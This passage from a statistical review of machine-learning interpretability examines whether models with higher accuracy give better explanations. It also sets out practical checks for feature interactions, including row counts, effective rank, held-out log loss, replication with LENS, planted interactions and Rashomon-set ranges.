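| Independent features | Naive Bayes | 92% | 50% | Much of the rule |
| Disjunction | Decision tree | 80% | 50% | Much of the rule |
| Clustered classes | Naive Bayes | 32% | 33% | Little or nothing |
| No relevant features | Logistic regression | 50% | 50% | Little or nothing |
| No relevant features | Neural network | 50% | 50% | Chance patterns |

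The first three rows fit the claim that accuracy and explanation quality improve together, but the last two do not, because both classifiers perform at chance and finding nothing is the correct result only for the logistic regression.

The choice of rules also makes a correlation between accuracy and explanation quality more likely. In one of the exclusive-or data sets, the class is the parity of three features and three others are irrelevant, so a model has to combine the right three to beat chance. Logistic regression failed to learn the rule, so its explanation gave no feature a significant contribution. Another data set, the standard benchmark Monks1, assigns class 1 when the first two features are equal or the fifth has the value 1. Naive Bayes learned the role of the fifth feature but missed the equality, and it misclassified a case that a boosted-tree model got right. A model has to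 find the interaction to be accurate on problems like these, but it can be accurate on a disjunction such as "x1 or x2" without doing so.

### Strings with known explanations

Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, generated strings of symbols from a formal grammar, a set of rules for building strings out of smaller blocks. A string is positive if the grammar used any one block more than a set number of times, and the correct explanation is the symbols in those blocks. With blocks of two bits and a threshold of two, 11000000 is positive because the block 00 appears three times, and its last six bits are the explanation. The string 11000110 is negative because its four blocks are all different. The positions that matter change from string to string, so a classifier cannot rely on a few fixed features.

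They trained random forests of 100 trees and explained the predictions with two methods. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions for altered copies of a case. They scored each method by k-accuracy, the share of the k features it selected that belong to the correct explanation. As the data sets grew from 1,000 to 5,000 strings, the classifier's AUC and SHAP's score both rose, but LIME's score hardly changed. Both methods explained the same forests, so whether a better classifier led to a better explanation depended on the method.

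A second experiment used random grammars of varying complexity, with 10,000 strings from each. The classifier's AUC correlated with SHAP's score at 0.62 and with LIME's at 0.46, averaged over four string lengths.

These correlations, however, compare different problems rather than rival models of one problem. Grammars with more rules were harder both to classify and to explain. Depending on string length, complexity had a correlation of between −0.76 and −0.95 with AUC and between −0.88 and −0.97 with SHAP's score. If only complexity connected AUC to SHAP's score, their correlation would be the product of these two figures, which averages 0.82 over the four lengths. This comparison is rough because the complexity figures use averages over many grammars, and averaging strengthens a correlation. Still, complexity alone could produce a correlation of 0.62, so an analyst choosing between two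 models of the same data could see no relationship between AUC and SHAP's score.

The scoring has two further limits. Yalcin and colleagues scored explanations only for positive strings that the classifier labelled correctly, so the score excludes its mistakes. An explanation also earns credit for naming the right symbols, whether or not it shows that they act together.

Explanation methods can disagree even when the model is accurate. On a real data set in the same paper, a random forest separated edible from poisonous mushrooms with an AUC of 0.98, but SHAP and LIME disagreed about the most important feature for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms (39%).

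### Image classifiers and expert annotations

In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues at the University of Waikato compared different models trained on the same data. They trained seven neural networks on each of two image collections and explained the networks' predictions with four methods that score every pixel. One collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with a box drawn around each bird. The other has 534 images, which the networks classify by whether they contain kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. Experts had marked the pixels that belong to the trees.

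Explanation quality is measured as an AUC over pixels, the probability that a random pixel inside the marked area scores higher than a random one outside it. The table gives the correlation between the networks' accuracy and their explanation quality. The columns that exclude AlexNet, the least accurate network on both collections, were recalculated from the published scores.

| Explanation method | Birds, seven networks | Birds, without AlexNet | Trees, seven networks | Trees, without AlexNet |
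|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided GradCAM | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Saliency | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GradientShap | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

On the bird photographs, AlexNet had an accuracy of 49.5%, while the other six networks ranged from 61.4% to 76.5%. Without AlexNet, the positive correlation almost disappears. Inception-V3 was the most accurate network, but ResNet-50, which was 0.7 points less accurate, had better explanations under all four methods.

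The correlation is more robust for the trees. Without DenseNet, the most accurate network there, the correlations are still between 0.42 and 0.76. But the test set has only 108 images, and the networks labelled between 100 and 106 of them correctly, so their accuracy ranking depends on very few images. With seven networks, even a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.95.

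Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 rounds of training. Accuracy and explanation quality were positively correlated for every network, method and collection, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.97. This is good evidence that a network usually comes to rely on more relevant pixels as it learns, but weaker evidence about which trained network to choose, because any two quantities that improve during training will be correlated.

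Known explanations can also help an analyst find an accurate model. Jia and colleagues used only 20% of the tree images for training and 10% for validation, then chose among the 50 versions of each network by a weighted average of validation accuracy and explanation quality. For AlexNet, an equal weighting raised the test accuracy of the chosen version from 81.2% to 82.1%. Six of the seven networks gained less than one percentage point each at their best weighting, and SqueezeNet did best with accuracy alone. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the best weighting was known only from the test results.

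### Additive models with nearly equal accuracy

When rival models have almost the same accuracy, their explanations can still differ greatly. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of additive model on ten real classification data sets. Four of them had average AUCs within about 0.2 percentage points of one another:

- the explainable boosting machine (EBM), without pair functions;
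- XGB, a version of XGBoost whose trees have a single split each;
- Spline, which fits smooth curves;
- FLAM, which fits flat steps and penalises jumps between them.

One data set covers 6,172 criminal defendants from Florida, and the task is to predict reoffending. On these data, Spline showed that risk rose strongly with length of stay, while FLAM showed no effect. The sharpest disagreement about race was between a fifth algorithm, EBM-BF, whose plot suggested no racial bias, and Spline and FLAM, which both showed an effect of race. EBM-BF is a variant of the EBM that always improves the most useful feature next. The three algorithms had AUCs of 74.5%, 74.3% and 74.2%, each varying by about 1.5 points between random splits of the data.

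Chang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to correlated features. An algorithm that relies on a few strong features can absorb the effect of race into them and leave the race curve flat. Its predictions may still differ by race, but readers could not tell this from the plots. This is the redundancy problem described earlier, applied to main effects.

An overall score can also hide poor predictions for small groups. On census income data, EBM-BF's log loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's over the whole population but 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category. The Florida data gave a similar result for Asian defendants, for whom EBM-BF's log loss was 6% higher, but there were only 31 of them.

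### Measuring fidelity to the data

Chang and colleagues use "data fidelity" to mean how well a model reflects the true patterns in the data. Since nobody knows the true patterns in real data, they estimate fidelity from prediction errors:

1. Hold out 15% of the data for testing.
2. Train five models of the same kind on random halves of the rest.
3. Average the five models' predictions and measure the loss of this average on the held-out cases.
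4. Repeat over eight rounds and rank the algorithms.

Averaging removes much of the variation between training samples, so the remaining loss comes mostly from label noise and the algorithm's systematic error. XGB had the least systematic error, followed by FLAM. But this measure is still based on predictions. Two algorithms that divide the same effect differently between race and a correlated feature can have identical averaged predictions, in which case they get the same score.

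They therefore built a second measure on data with known answers. They kept the features of six real data sets, trained five additive models on each, and used each model's probabilities to generate new labels. This gave 30 semi-synthetic data sets for which the generating model's curves are the true ones. They then trained each algorithm on the new labels and measured the average absolute gap between its curves and the true ones, summed over features. For each data set, they scaled the results so that the best algorithm scored 100 and the worst 0. An algorithm's worst-case fidelity is its lowest score over the five generators.

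The choice of generator strongly affected the results, because each algorithm best recovered data generated by its own type of model. Spline fitted the smooth curves from a spline generator well and the steps from FLAM badly, and FLAM did the reverse. A simulation therefore favors learners that resemble its generator. Worst-case performance over several generators is a fairer test, though it covers only the generators that the analyst included.

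The table compares this score with average AUC on the ten real data sets. The last column shows how many places lower, on average, each algorithm ranked on fidelity than on accuracy on the semi-synthetic data, counting cases where it ranked no lower as zero.

| Algorithm | Average AUC, real data | Worst-case fidelity | Rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 86.6% | 38.1 | 0.47 |
| XGB | 86.6% | 52.2 | 0.62 |
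| Spline | 86.5% | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| FLAM | 86.4% | 53.8 | 0.50 |
| EBM-BF | 86.2% | 22.8 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 85.3% | 20.3 | 0.63 |

Spline had the largest gap, so its accuracy was the most misleading guide to the fidelity of its curves, especially when the true curves had jumps. Accuracy still gave some indication of fidelity. The average gap was 0.72, compared with 0.97 for two unrelated rankings if the ranks run from 1 to 6. The two least accurate algorithms in the table also had the lowest fidelity. Among the four most accurate, fidelity ranged from 35 to 54, and FLAM, the least accurate of the four, had the highest.

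Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models such as the EBM and XGB partly because they detected sudden changes in real data. In records of intensive-care patients, the EBM found drops in the risk of death near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. The drops are plausible because doctors treat patients more aggressively at these thresholds. Spline and FLAM missed them. But when a spline model generated the labels, so that the true curve was smooth, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. A sudden change in their plots is therefore weaker evidence of a real one than the intensive-care results suggest.

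None of the models in the table could represent interactions, so these results concern only main effects. The comparison also includes two models that could. XGBoost with trees of depth three had an average AUC of 86.6%, no higher than the EBM's. On the intensive-care data, however, a random forest reached 86.0% while the best additive model reached 83.5%, a difference that missing interactions could explain. With pair functions, the algorithms could also differ in which pairs they include and how they divide effects between curves and pairs.

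### Changing accuracy through sample size

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, varied accuracy by training models on smaller and smaller subsets of the same data. They used 25 real binary classification data sets and held out 30% of each for testing. At each training size, they drew 200 bootstrap samples, trained the models, and ranked the features by importance. They grouped the results by the F1 score of the models' predictions.

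They scored the rankings on stability and trueness. Stability is the average agreement between pairs of rankings, with the most weight on the top places. Trueness is meant to be the probability of obtaining the correct ranking. Because the correct ranking is unknown, they instead used the share of samples whose top three features matched the most frequent top three.

Both scores rose with predictive performance. At low F1 scores (0.50 to 0.65), XGBoost explained with SHAP had the most stable and "true" rankings of overall importance. At high F1 scores (above 0.80), logistic regression coefficients did best. Liu and Udell conclude that a simpler model may give better explanations when several kinds of model predict well.

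The conclusion about stability is sound, but the trueness score does not measure whether rankings are correct. Liu and Udell argue that the probability of the correct ranking equals their score if that ranking is the most frequent one, and is lower otherwise. This argument is valid, but it shows only that the score is an upper limit on that probability. For example, a method that returns the same wrong ranking every time scores 1, although its probability of returning the correct ranking is 0.

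Adding a third feature to the exclusive-or population shows how this can happen. In that population, the side effect has a probability of 0.8 in patients on exactly one drug and 0.2 in the others. The third feature is a yes/no variable, independent of the drugs, that raises these probabilities by 0.05 when it is yes and lowers them by 0.05 when it is no. The drugs matter far more than this feature, since adding or removing one changes the risk by 60 percentage points. But a logistic regression without product terms has true coefficients of zero for both drugs and 0.40 for the third feature. It would rank the third feature first in about 95% of samples of 1,000 patients and in almost all samples of 4,000. If only the top feature were scored, the model's trueness would approach 1 as the sample grew, even though its explanation would be wrong.

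Bootstrap samples are also a weak stand-in for truth because they all come from one data set. Their most frequent ranking tends to be that data set's ranking, which can reflect chance patterns. Liu and Udell's results therefore show that feature rankings become more repeatable as training samples grow and accuracy improves, but not that they become more correct. With a suitable model and independent features, both would happen.

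Simulations with known interactions provide a better test of models with similar accuracy. The model that predicted slightly better gave the worse explanation in the 2025 Bayesian-network experiment by Chubarian and colleagues and, at 25,000 steps, in the 2026 time-series comparison by Kuskova and colleagues. Neither experiment has enough independent models to show that accuracy and recovery are unrelated near the optimum.

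### Why the correlation weakens near the optimum

A correlation depends on how much the models being compared differ. Suppose explanation quality rises in a straight line with accuracy, plus scatter of constant size, and the correlation over a wide range of models is r. If an analyst looks only at models whose accuracies have u times the original spread, the correlation becomes

r′ = u·r/√(1 − r² + u²r²)

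Starting from a correlation of 0.62, as in the string experiment, the formula gives these values:

| Spread of accuracy compared with the original | Correlation |
|---|---|
| the same | 0.62 |
| one half | 0.37 |
| one quarter | 0.19 |
| one tenth | 0.08 |

So even if the same linear relationship held everywhere, accuracy would be almost useless for choosing among models with a tenth of the original spread. The relationship can be even weaker near the optimum, because accuracy stops changing once a model predicts every label correctly.

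The running example shows both effects. The table gives the relative coefficient error for five models, first for the main effects and interaction together, then for the interaction alone. The model that includes only drug A predicts a risk of 40% without the drug and 65% with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Error, all terms | Error, interaction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 52.5% | 100% | 100% |
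| Drug A only | 62.5% | 76% | 100% |
| Best additive fit | 67.5% | 39% | 100% |
| Invented model with a positive interaction | 67.5% | 55% | 136% |
| Truth | 67.5% | 0% | 0% |

Over all five models, accuracy has a correlation of −0.81 with the error in all terms, so the more accurate models have better explanations overall. The last three models are equally accurate, so accuracy cannot predict which of them has the better explanation. For the interaction alone, the correlation over all five is only −0.19. The exact figures depend on which models the table includes, but they show that a strong correlation can come almost entirely from the main effects. A model can predict well here without the interaction, as long as it gets the main effects roughly right.

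Accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to reject a model. If one model reaches 67.5% on a large test set and another only 62.5%, the weaker model has missed something that affects the labels. But accuracy is a poor way to choose among the leading models, and on an easy problem most models may be close to the best accuracy. If many analysts each trained the four-group classifier on their own 400 patients, about 96% of them would get a classifier with exactly the optimal accuracy, yet 95% of their estimates of the interaction would be spread between about −2.2 and −0.5.

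## Checking the interactions when the true ones are unknown

Nobody can calculate explanation error on real data without the true explanation. An analyst can still check whether rival interactions could be distinguished using the data, whether a fitted interaction holds on new data, and how strong an interaction the learner could have missed. The easiest checks need no model, so they come first.

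### Counting rows before fitting

The first check is to count how many rows contain each combination of the candidate features. Suppose a sample of 400 patients matches the running example exactly and also includes the pharmacy record of drug B, which agrees with the patient record in 98% of cases.

| Drug B in patient record | Drug B in pharmacy record | Patients not on drug A | Patients on drug A |
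|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98 | 98 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 98 | 98 |

Using either record alone, the analyst has 100 patients for each drug combination, which is enough to look for an interaction. But only the four patients on drug A whose records disagree provide direct evidence of which record the interaction involves. Even if the analyst knew the coefficients of both rival models exactly, the wrong model would fit better in roughly three in ten such samples.

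The analyst should also count the positives and negatives within each combination, because the smallest of these counts limits the precision of the interaction estimate. Numeric features must first be divided into ranges. Two features with three ranges each give nine cells, and if a corner cell is empty, any interaction the model shows there is extrapolated.

Counting the rows for every combination of feature values becomes impractical with many features. Twenty yes/no features have more than a million combinations, so most would have no rows in a typical sample. The analyst can instead count rows for each suspected pair and its closest substitutes, and use a single summary number for larger groups.

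### Effective rank

Kuskova and colleagues use the effective rank of the candidate features' covariance matrix as this summary. If λ1, λ2 and so on are the eigenvalues of the matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, then

effective rank = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals the number of features when the data vary equally in every direction, and falls towards 1 as the data concentrate along a single line. In a time series, each feature contributes several past values, so the maximum is the number of features times the number of past values per feature.

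For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and the formula becomes 2/(1 + ρ²).

| Correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The two records of drug B have a correlation of 0.96. Their effective rank is 1.04, almost the same as that of exact copies, although a large enough sample could make the two records distinguishable. A low effective rank is therefore a warning to check the row counts again.

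Standardising matters because the formula depends on units. If one of two independent features had ten times the standard deviation of the other, their effective rank would be 1.02 instead of 2.

A high effective rank does not guarantee that a model can recover the interactions. Suppose a third feature is "yes" for patients who take exactly one of the two drugs. It has no correlation with either drug, so the three features have the maximum effective rank of 3. But a main effect of this feature and an interaction between the drugs are the same function, so no model can separate them. Counting the rows for each combination of the three features would reveal the problem, because four of the eight combinations would be empty.

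In the simulations by Kuskova and colleagues, raising the correlation between the two gate variables to 1 lowered their effective rank from 3.00 to 1.54, out of a maximum of 4. The errors in the fitted gates grew and became more variable as the rank fell. The researchers then calculated effective rank for three kinds of real data.

| Data | Suspected interaction | Effective rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
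| Beijing air quality | Temperature changes the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone | 4.04 to 4.12 | Temperature ranked first at all four sites |
| Beijing air quality | Wind speed changes the effect of fine particles (PM2.5) on PM10 | Below 3.02 | Wind speed never ranked first |
| World development indicators | Investment changes the effect of resource income on economic growth | 4.47 | Two seeds chose different variables |
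| Stock-market volatility | The S&P 500 changes how volatility spreads between other indices | 1.49 to 1.97 | The S&P 500 ranked first in 5 of 12 cases |

The ozone result agrees with textbook chemistry, and temperature scored between 2 and 59 times as high as the runner-up. The wind result is harder to interpret because dew point ranked first at three of the four sites, so wind speed may be the wrong variable. The eight Beijing fits come from only two questions about one city, so they are weak evidence that effective rank predicts success.

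The development data cover 265 countries and regions from 1970 to 2023. Kuskova and colleagues report an effective rank of 4.47 for them, out of a maximum of 4. This is impossible under the formula, so one of the figures must be wrong. They treat the value as high, but the model selected investment under one seed and trade openness under the other, and the fitted effects changed sign between seeds. The model with interactions also predicted slightly worse than the additive one, with a squared error of 1.26 against 1.19.

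Before fitting models to the volatility data, the researchers predicted that the results would be unreliable. The leading variable differed across all four target indices, and the model with interactions beat the additive model for only one index.

### Comparing log loss on held-out data

The analyst should compare a model that includes the interaction with one that omits it, on cases that were not used to fit either model. The comparison should include accuracy because users care about it, but both models can be equally accurate, as they are in the running example.

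Log loss can separate them, but it needs a large test set. When the true gap in log loss is small, dividing 15.7 by that gap gives the approximate number of test cases needed for an 80% chance of observing a gap at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The interaction of −1.35 lowers log loss by 0.012 nats, so detecting it takes about 1,300 test patients. An interaction of −0.3 lowers it by about 0.0005 nats, so detecting it takes about 33,000. Testing the product term directly in a logistic model takes a quarter as many patients. The direct test is the better use of a small sample if the pair was chosen in advance and the logistic form is adequate.

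Adding a pair term can lower log loss even when the pair does not interact. *Beyond Interaction Scores* describes simulations in which an explainable boosting machine (EBM) could include up to 20 pairs and chose the number by validation loss. Only three pairs truly interacted, but the EBM included all 20 in every run. Across the simulations, 83% of its false pairs contained one feature with a main effect, because pair terms can make up for errors in the fitted main effects. The additive model used for comparison should therefore have main effects as flexible as those in the model with interactions.

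The same paper reports the opposite result on real credit data. On 10,459 applications with 23 features, an additive model had a log loss of 0.551. Adding all 253 feature pairs raised it to 0.592, and an unrestricted boosted-tree model was also worse than the additive model, at 0.563. Interactions may exist in those data, but this sample gives no predictive evidence for them.

### Refitting with new seeds and new data

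Refitting with a new random seed shows whether the result depends on the learner's starting point. Testing whether it depends on chance patterns in the sample takes a refit on new data, because those patterns stay the same under every seed. Deterministic learners such as logistic regression pass the seed test automatically, since the seed doesn't change their result.

Bootstrap samples, which draw rows from the original data with replacement, also preserve chance patterns. With 100 features, the estimate for the strongest false pair in a sample is typically about 3.8 standard errors from zero. Bootstrap estimates scatter around that value, so the pair would exceed 1.96 standard errors in about 97% of bootstrap samples, but in only 5% of new samples from the population. Frequent reappearance across bootstrap samples is therefore weak evidence that a pair is real if the analyst found it by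 searching the same data.

Splitting the data in half gives a stricter test, provided the analyst searches for interactions only in the first half and checks them in the second. If the analyst picks the strongest false pair from the full sample and then splits the data, the pair will appear in both halves about 70% of the time, because the chance pattern is spread over both.

Splitting the sample in half reduces statistical power. With 400 patients, the second half has 200, and the real interaction of −1.35 would reach significance there only 58% of the time. A failure to replicate is evidence against an interaction, but how strong that evidence is depends on the sample size.

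*Beyond Interaction Scores* turns replication into a formal test called LENS:

1. Divide the data into three parts, and train one model on the first part and another on the second with the same algorithm.
2. For each pair, calculate each model's average prediction at every combination of the two features' values, and subtract the main effects. This leaves one interaction table per model.
3. Calculate the share of the first table's pattern that the second reproduces. If r1 and r2 are the tables and ⟨ , ⟩ is the weighted average of their cell-by-cell products, the share is ⟨r1, r2⟩/⟨r1, r1⟩.
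4. Use the third part of the data to test whether the reproduced strength exceeds a minimum, and correct for the number of pairs.

For two yes/no features, the share is the second model's interaction divided by the first's. To meet the minimum, a pair must reproduce at least a quarter of its strength and move predictions by at least 2% of their standard deviation. Without the second condition, the test would keep negligible patterns that both models happened to share.

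The paper applies LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features. The interaction between a car's age and brand was the strongest in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. Most of this interaction came from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand. The interaction between a car's age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Both models found regional differences among new cars, but most of these differences did not match.

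The average number of pairs that replicated rose from 6.6 when each model was trained on 20,000 policies to 12 when each was trained on about 180,000. Of the pairs that replicated in the smaller samples, 73% also replicated in the larger ones. With 20,000 policies, on average only two of the first model's seven strongest pairs replicated, so a ranking from a single fit mostly reflected noise.

### Why stability is not proof

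If two models fitted to the same population include different interactions, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Models that agree can still share the same error. *Beyond Interaction Scores* proves that comparing models trained on separate data cancels their independent errors on average but does not remove any systematic error in the algorithm.

For example, suppose a decision tree with three leaves splits on drug A and then, only among patients not on drug A, splits on drug B. The tree gives drug B no effect among patients on drug A, so its leaf probabilities imply an interaction of −1.79 in the running example. If the class probability for patients on both drugs were 0.9, the true interaction would be zero, but the tree would still imply −1.79. A larger sample would make this false interaction more stable.

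Correlated features can also produce stable errors. In one simulation from the same paper, two features interacted, and each had a near-copy that correlated with it at 0.9. Each data set had 20,000 rows and 50 features. All three methods found every true pair, and the table gives the average share of reported pairs that were false.

| Simulated data | LENS with boosted trees | LENS with a neural network | EBM, pairs chosen by validation loss |
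|---|---|---|---|
| Three true pairs | 1% | 0% | 85% |
| One true pair, with a near-copy of each feature | 67% | 3% | 48% |

With boosted trees, LENS reported two false pairs alongside the true one in 19 of 20 runs. Each false pair replaced a feature with its near-copy, and both models had assigned part of the interaction to the copy. The neural network rarely did this, which suggests that agreement between two different algorithms would be stronger evidence than agreement between two fits of the same algorithm, but the paper did not test this. Its simulations also used numeric outcomes with little noise, so yes/no outcomes would probably need more data.

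Stable results can also be wrong because the feature that really changes an effect is missing from the data. Kuskova and colleagues think the hardest error to notice occurs when an interaction involves more features than the model allows, because the model can still fit well.

### Planting a known interaction

If an interaction does not appear, the analyst needs to know whether the learner would have found it. One way to find out is to plant an interaction of the suspected size in the real data:

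1. Fit an additive model to the real data and take its log-odds for each row.
2. Add an interaction of the chosen size between the two features, and adjust the intercept to keep the overall share of positives the same.
3. Draw a new label for each row from the resulting probability.
4. Run the whole procedure on the relabelled data, including tuning and the search for pairs.
5. Repeat with new labels at least 100 times, and do the same with a planted interaction of zero.

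The real features keep their correlations and rare combinations, which a fully artificial data set might lack. The following counts are invented for a hypothetical analyst who has ten features for each of 400 patients and relabels the data 100 times for each planted size.

| Size of the planted interaction | Data sets in which the learner reported the drug pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 100 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 100 |
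| 0.70 | 16 of 100 |
| 1.35 | 68 of 100 |

Suppose the analyst initially thinks that an interaction of 1.35 is as likely as none. If the learner reports the pair on the real labels, the probability that the interaction exists rises from 50% to 68/(68 + 1), or about 99%. If the learner does not report it, the probability falls to 32/(32 + 99), or 24%. For an interaction of 0.30, the probability falls only to 49% when the learner does not report the pair, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence against the interaction.

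The result depends on the starting probability. If the analyst had no reason to suspect the drugs and thought that exactly one of the 45 possible pairs interacted, a report of the drug pair would raise the probability that they interact from 2% to only about 61%. The analyst also needs more than 100 repetitions with a planted interaction of zero, because one report in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would lower the 99% to 93%.

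The test can also measure how often the learner confuses similar features. For example, the analyst plants an interaction between drug A and the patient record of drug B, then counts how often the learner selects the pharmacy record of drug B instead.

The results depend on which interaction the analyst plants. A learner that finds a simple product may miss an interaction confined to a narrow age range. If the additive model in the first step missed a curve in a main effect, the relabelled data will be easier to learn from than the real data. A high success rate in recovering the planted interaction does not show that the interaction exists in the real data.

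### The range across near-optimal models

The last check measures how much an interaction could differ in other models that fit almost as well. The analyst searches these models, called the Rashomon set, for the weakest and strongest versions of the interaction and reports both. The range depends on how much worse a model can fit and still be included, so the analyst needs a reason for the tolerance they choose.

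For a single coefficient in a logistic model, statistical theory suggests a tolerance of 1.92/n nats per case, where n is the number of training cases. The resulting range is approximately the 95% confidence interval. The table assumes that the best-fitting interaction is −1.35.

| Patients | Tolerance (nats) | Range of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0048 | −2.2 to −0.5 |
| 1,600 | 0.0012 | −1.8 to −0.9 |
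| 6,400 | 0.0003 | −1.6 to −1.1 |

With a tolerance of 1% of the log loss, the range would be about −2.3 to −0.4 at every sample size, so it would not show the benefit of more data.

When no single coefficient in a model measures an interaction, Li and colleagues score the interaction by shuffling features. The score is φ12 − φ1 − φ2, where φ1 and φ2 are the increases in loss after shuffling x1 and x2 separately, and φ12 is the increase after shuffling both. They start from one trained model, rescale its inputs in small steps until the loss exceeds the tolerance, and record the lowest and highest scores along the way.

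The quadratic formula illustrates the problem. Suppose one model returns the root with the plus sign and another returns the root with the minus sign. Both solve the equation without error, but the coefficients interact differently in the two formulas.

The score should be used with care. The table gives the score, with squared error as the loss, for three models of the running example that all have the optimal accuracy.

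| Model | Interaction (log-odds) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | −1.35 | −0.0113 |
| Best additive fit | 0 | −0.0006 |
| Invented model with a positive interaction | +0.49 | +0.0019 |

The additive model has a small nonzero score because squared error is computed on probabilities, where the model is not exactly additive. With independent features and squared error, a negative score means that the interaction in the model has the same sign as the one in the data, whether that sign is positive or negative. A report should therefore also give the pair table or signed coefficient to show the interaction's direction.

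Correlated features can distort the score further. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which x2 is a copy of x1 and neither relates to the outcome. The model predicts x1 − x2, which is always zero. Shuffling x1 breaks the match and raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so x1 appears important. Shuffling x2, or both features separately, also raises the error to 3. The interaction score is then 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, although neither the data nor the model contains an interaction.

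Any search is also likely to understate the range. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, note that ten yes/no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four, so researchers usually sample the set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the name "empirical Rashomon set" for the near-optimal models that particular training procedures reach. Laberge and colleagues warn that a few independent refits may miss much of the disagreement.

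Including more types of model can change how important a feature appears. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a Rashomon set of decision trees with one that covers several model classes. One particular feature had an importance near zero or near one in most of the trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the broader set.

The software that trains the models also matters. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, ran two automated training packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 two-class data sets. They took the feature that most near-optimal models ranked among their most important and calculated the share of models that did not. At small tolerances, this share was close to zero for most data sets with AutoGluon but noticeably higher with H2O, and it rose with the tolerance in both. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since H2O could train at most 20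 models and importance was measured differently for some of them. The study covers single features, but the same calculation would work for pairs.

Laberge and colleagues recommend making only statements that hold for all near-optimal models. With 400 patients, every interaction in the range is negative, so the analyst can report the sign but not a precise size. Averaging the models is not a substitute, because in their example with two equivalent features, the average of five networks predicted better than any single network but still ranked one feature above the other.

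### When a check fails

| Failed check | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Some combinations have few or no rows | Rare or redundant features | Collect those rows, or merge the features |
| Low effective rank | Candidate features that vary together | Remove or merge redundant features |
| No improvement in log loss | No interaction, or too few test cases | Calculate the smallest gain that the test set could show |
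| The pair changes with the seed | Redundant features, an unreliable search or the wrong form of interaction | Inspect the substitutes, and try another learner |
| The pair disappears in new data | A chance pattern, or low power | Plant an interaction of the same size |
| The learner rarely finds a planted interaction | Too small a sample, or an unsuitable learner | Narrow the candidate list, collect more data or change the learner |
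| The range includes zero | Too little information | Report the interaction as undetermined |

**Collecting rows where the explanations differ** often requires far less data than enlarging the whole sample. To decide between the two records of drug B, the analyst could collect patients on drug A whose records don't match. If the coefficients were known, about 30 such patients would make the correct model fit better in roughly 95% of samples. Random sampling would need about 3,000 patients to include that many. The analyst must select the extra patients by their features, not by whether they had the side effect, because selecting by outcome within some groups would change the class probabilities. The analyst should still weight the main effects by the original population.

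The analyst could merge the redundant features by replacing the two records with one feature that is "yes" if either shows drug B. The model can then show that drug A interacts with drug B, and the analyst can leave open which record is the better measure. Kuskova and colleagues give similar advice for cases where effective rank is low, and note that longer training does not help.

Narrowing the candidate list reduces the number of chance patterns and the required sample size, as the earlier power calculations showed. The choice has to be based on prior knowledge or separate data, because removing pairs that look weak in the same sample makes the remaining pairs appear more convincing than they are.

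Researchers can report an interaction as undetermined, as Kuskova and colleagues did with the development data. They reported no evidence of a strong interaction that could be recovered reliably, but did not claim that no interaction existed.

### What to report

Kim and colleagues put each feature's importance, coefficient and confidence interval in one table, along with measures of fit and stability. A similar table works for interactions. The example below uses invented entries for the 400 patients.

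| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | 400 patients, 100 on each drug combination; the smallest outcome count is 20 |
| Scale and definition | Log-odds; the effect of drug A with drug B minus its effect without drug B |
| Search | The drug pair chosen in advance; 45 pairs available to the learner |
| Redundant features | Two records of drug B, which disagree for 8 patients |
| Estimate | −1.35, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to −0.5 |
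| Held-out comparison | Log loss lower by 0.010 nats, with a standard error of 0.008; accuracy unchanged |
| Refits | Found with 20 of 20 seeds; found in the first half of the data and negative but not significant in the second |
| Planted interactions | Found in 68 of 100 data sets at a size of 1.35, and in 1 of 100 at zero |
| Near-optimal models | All negative at a tolerance of 0.0048 nats |
| Conclusion | Probably a negative interaction; its size and the better record of drug B are undetermined |

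The search entry affects how to read the interval. Kim and colleagues caution that their intervals do not account for feature selection, and the same caution applies to an interaction that a learner picked from many. If the analyst had found the drug pair by searching all 45 pairs, the interval from −2.2 to −0.5 would be too optimistic, and the analyst should replace it with an estimate from data not used in the search.
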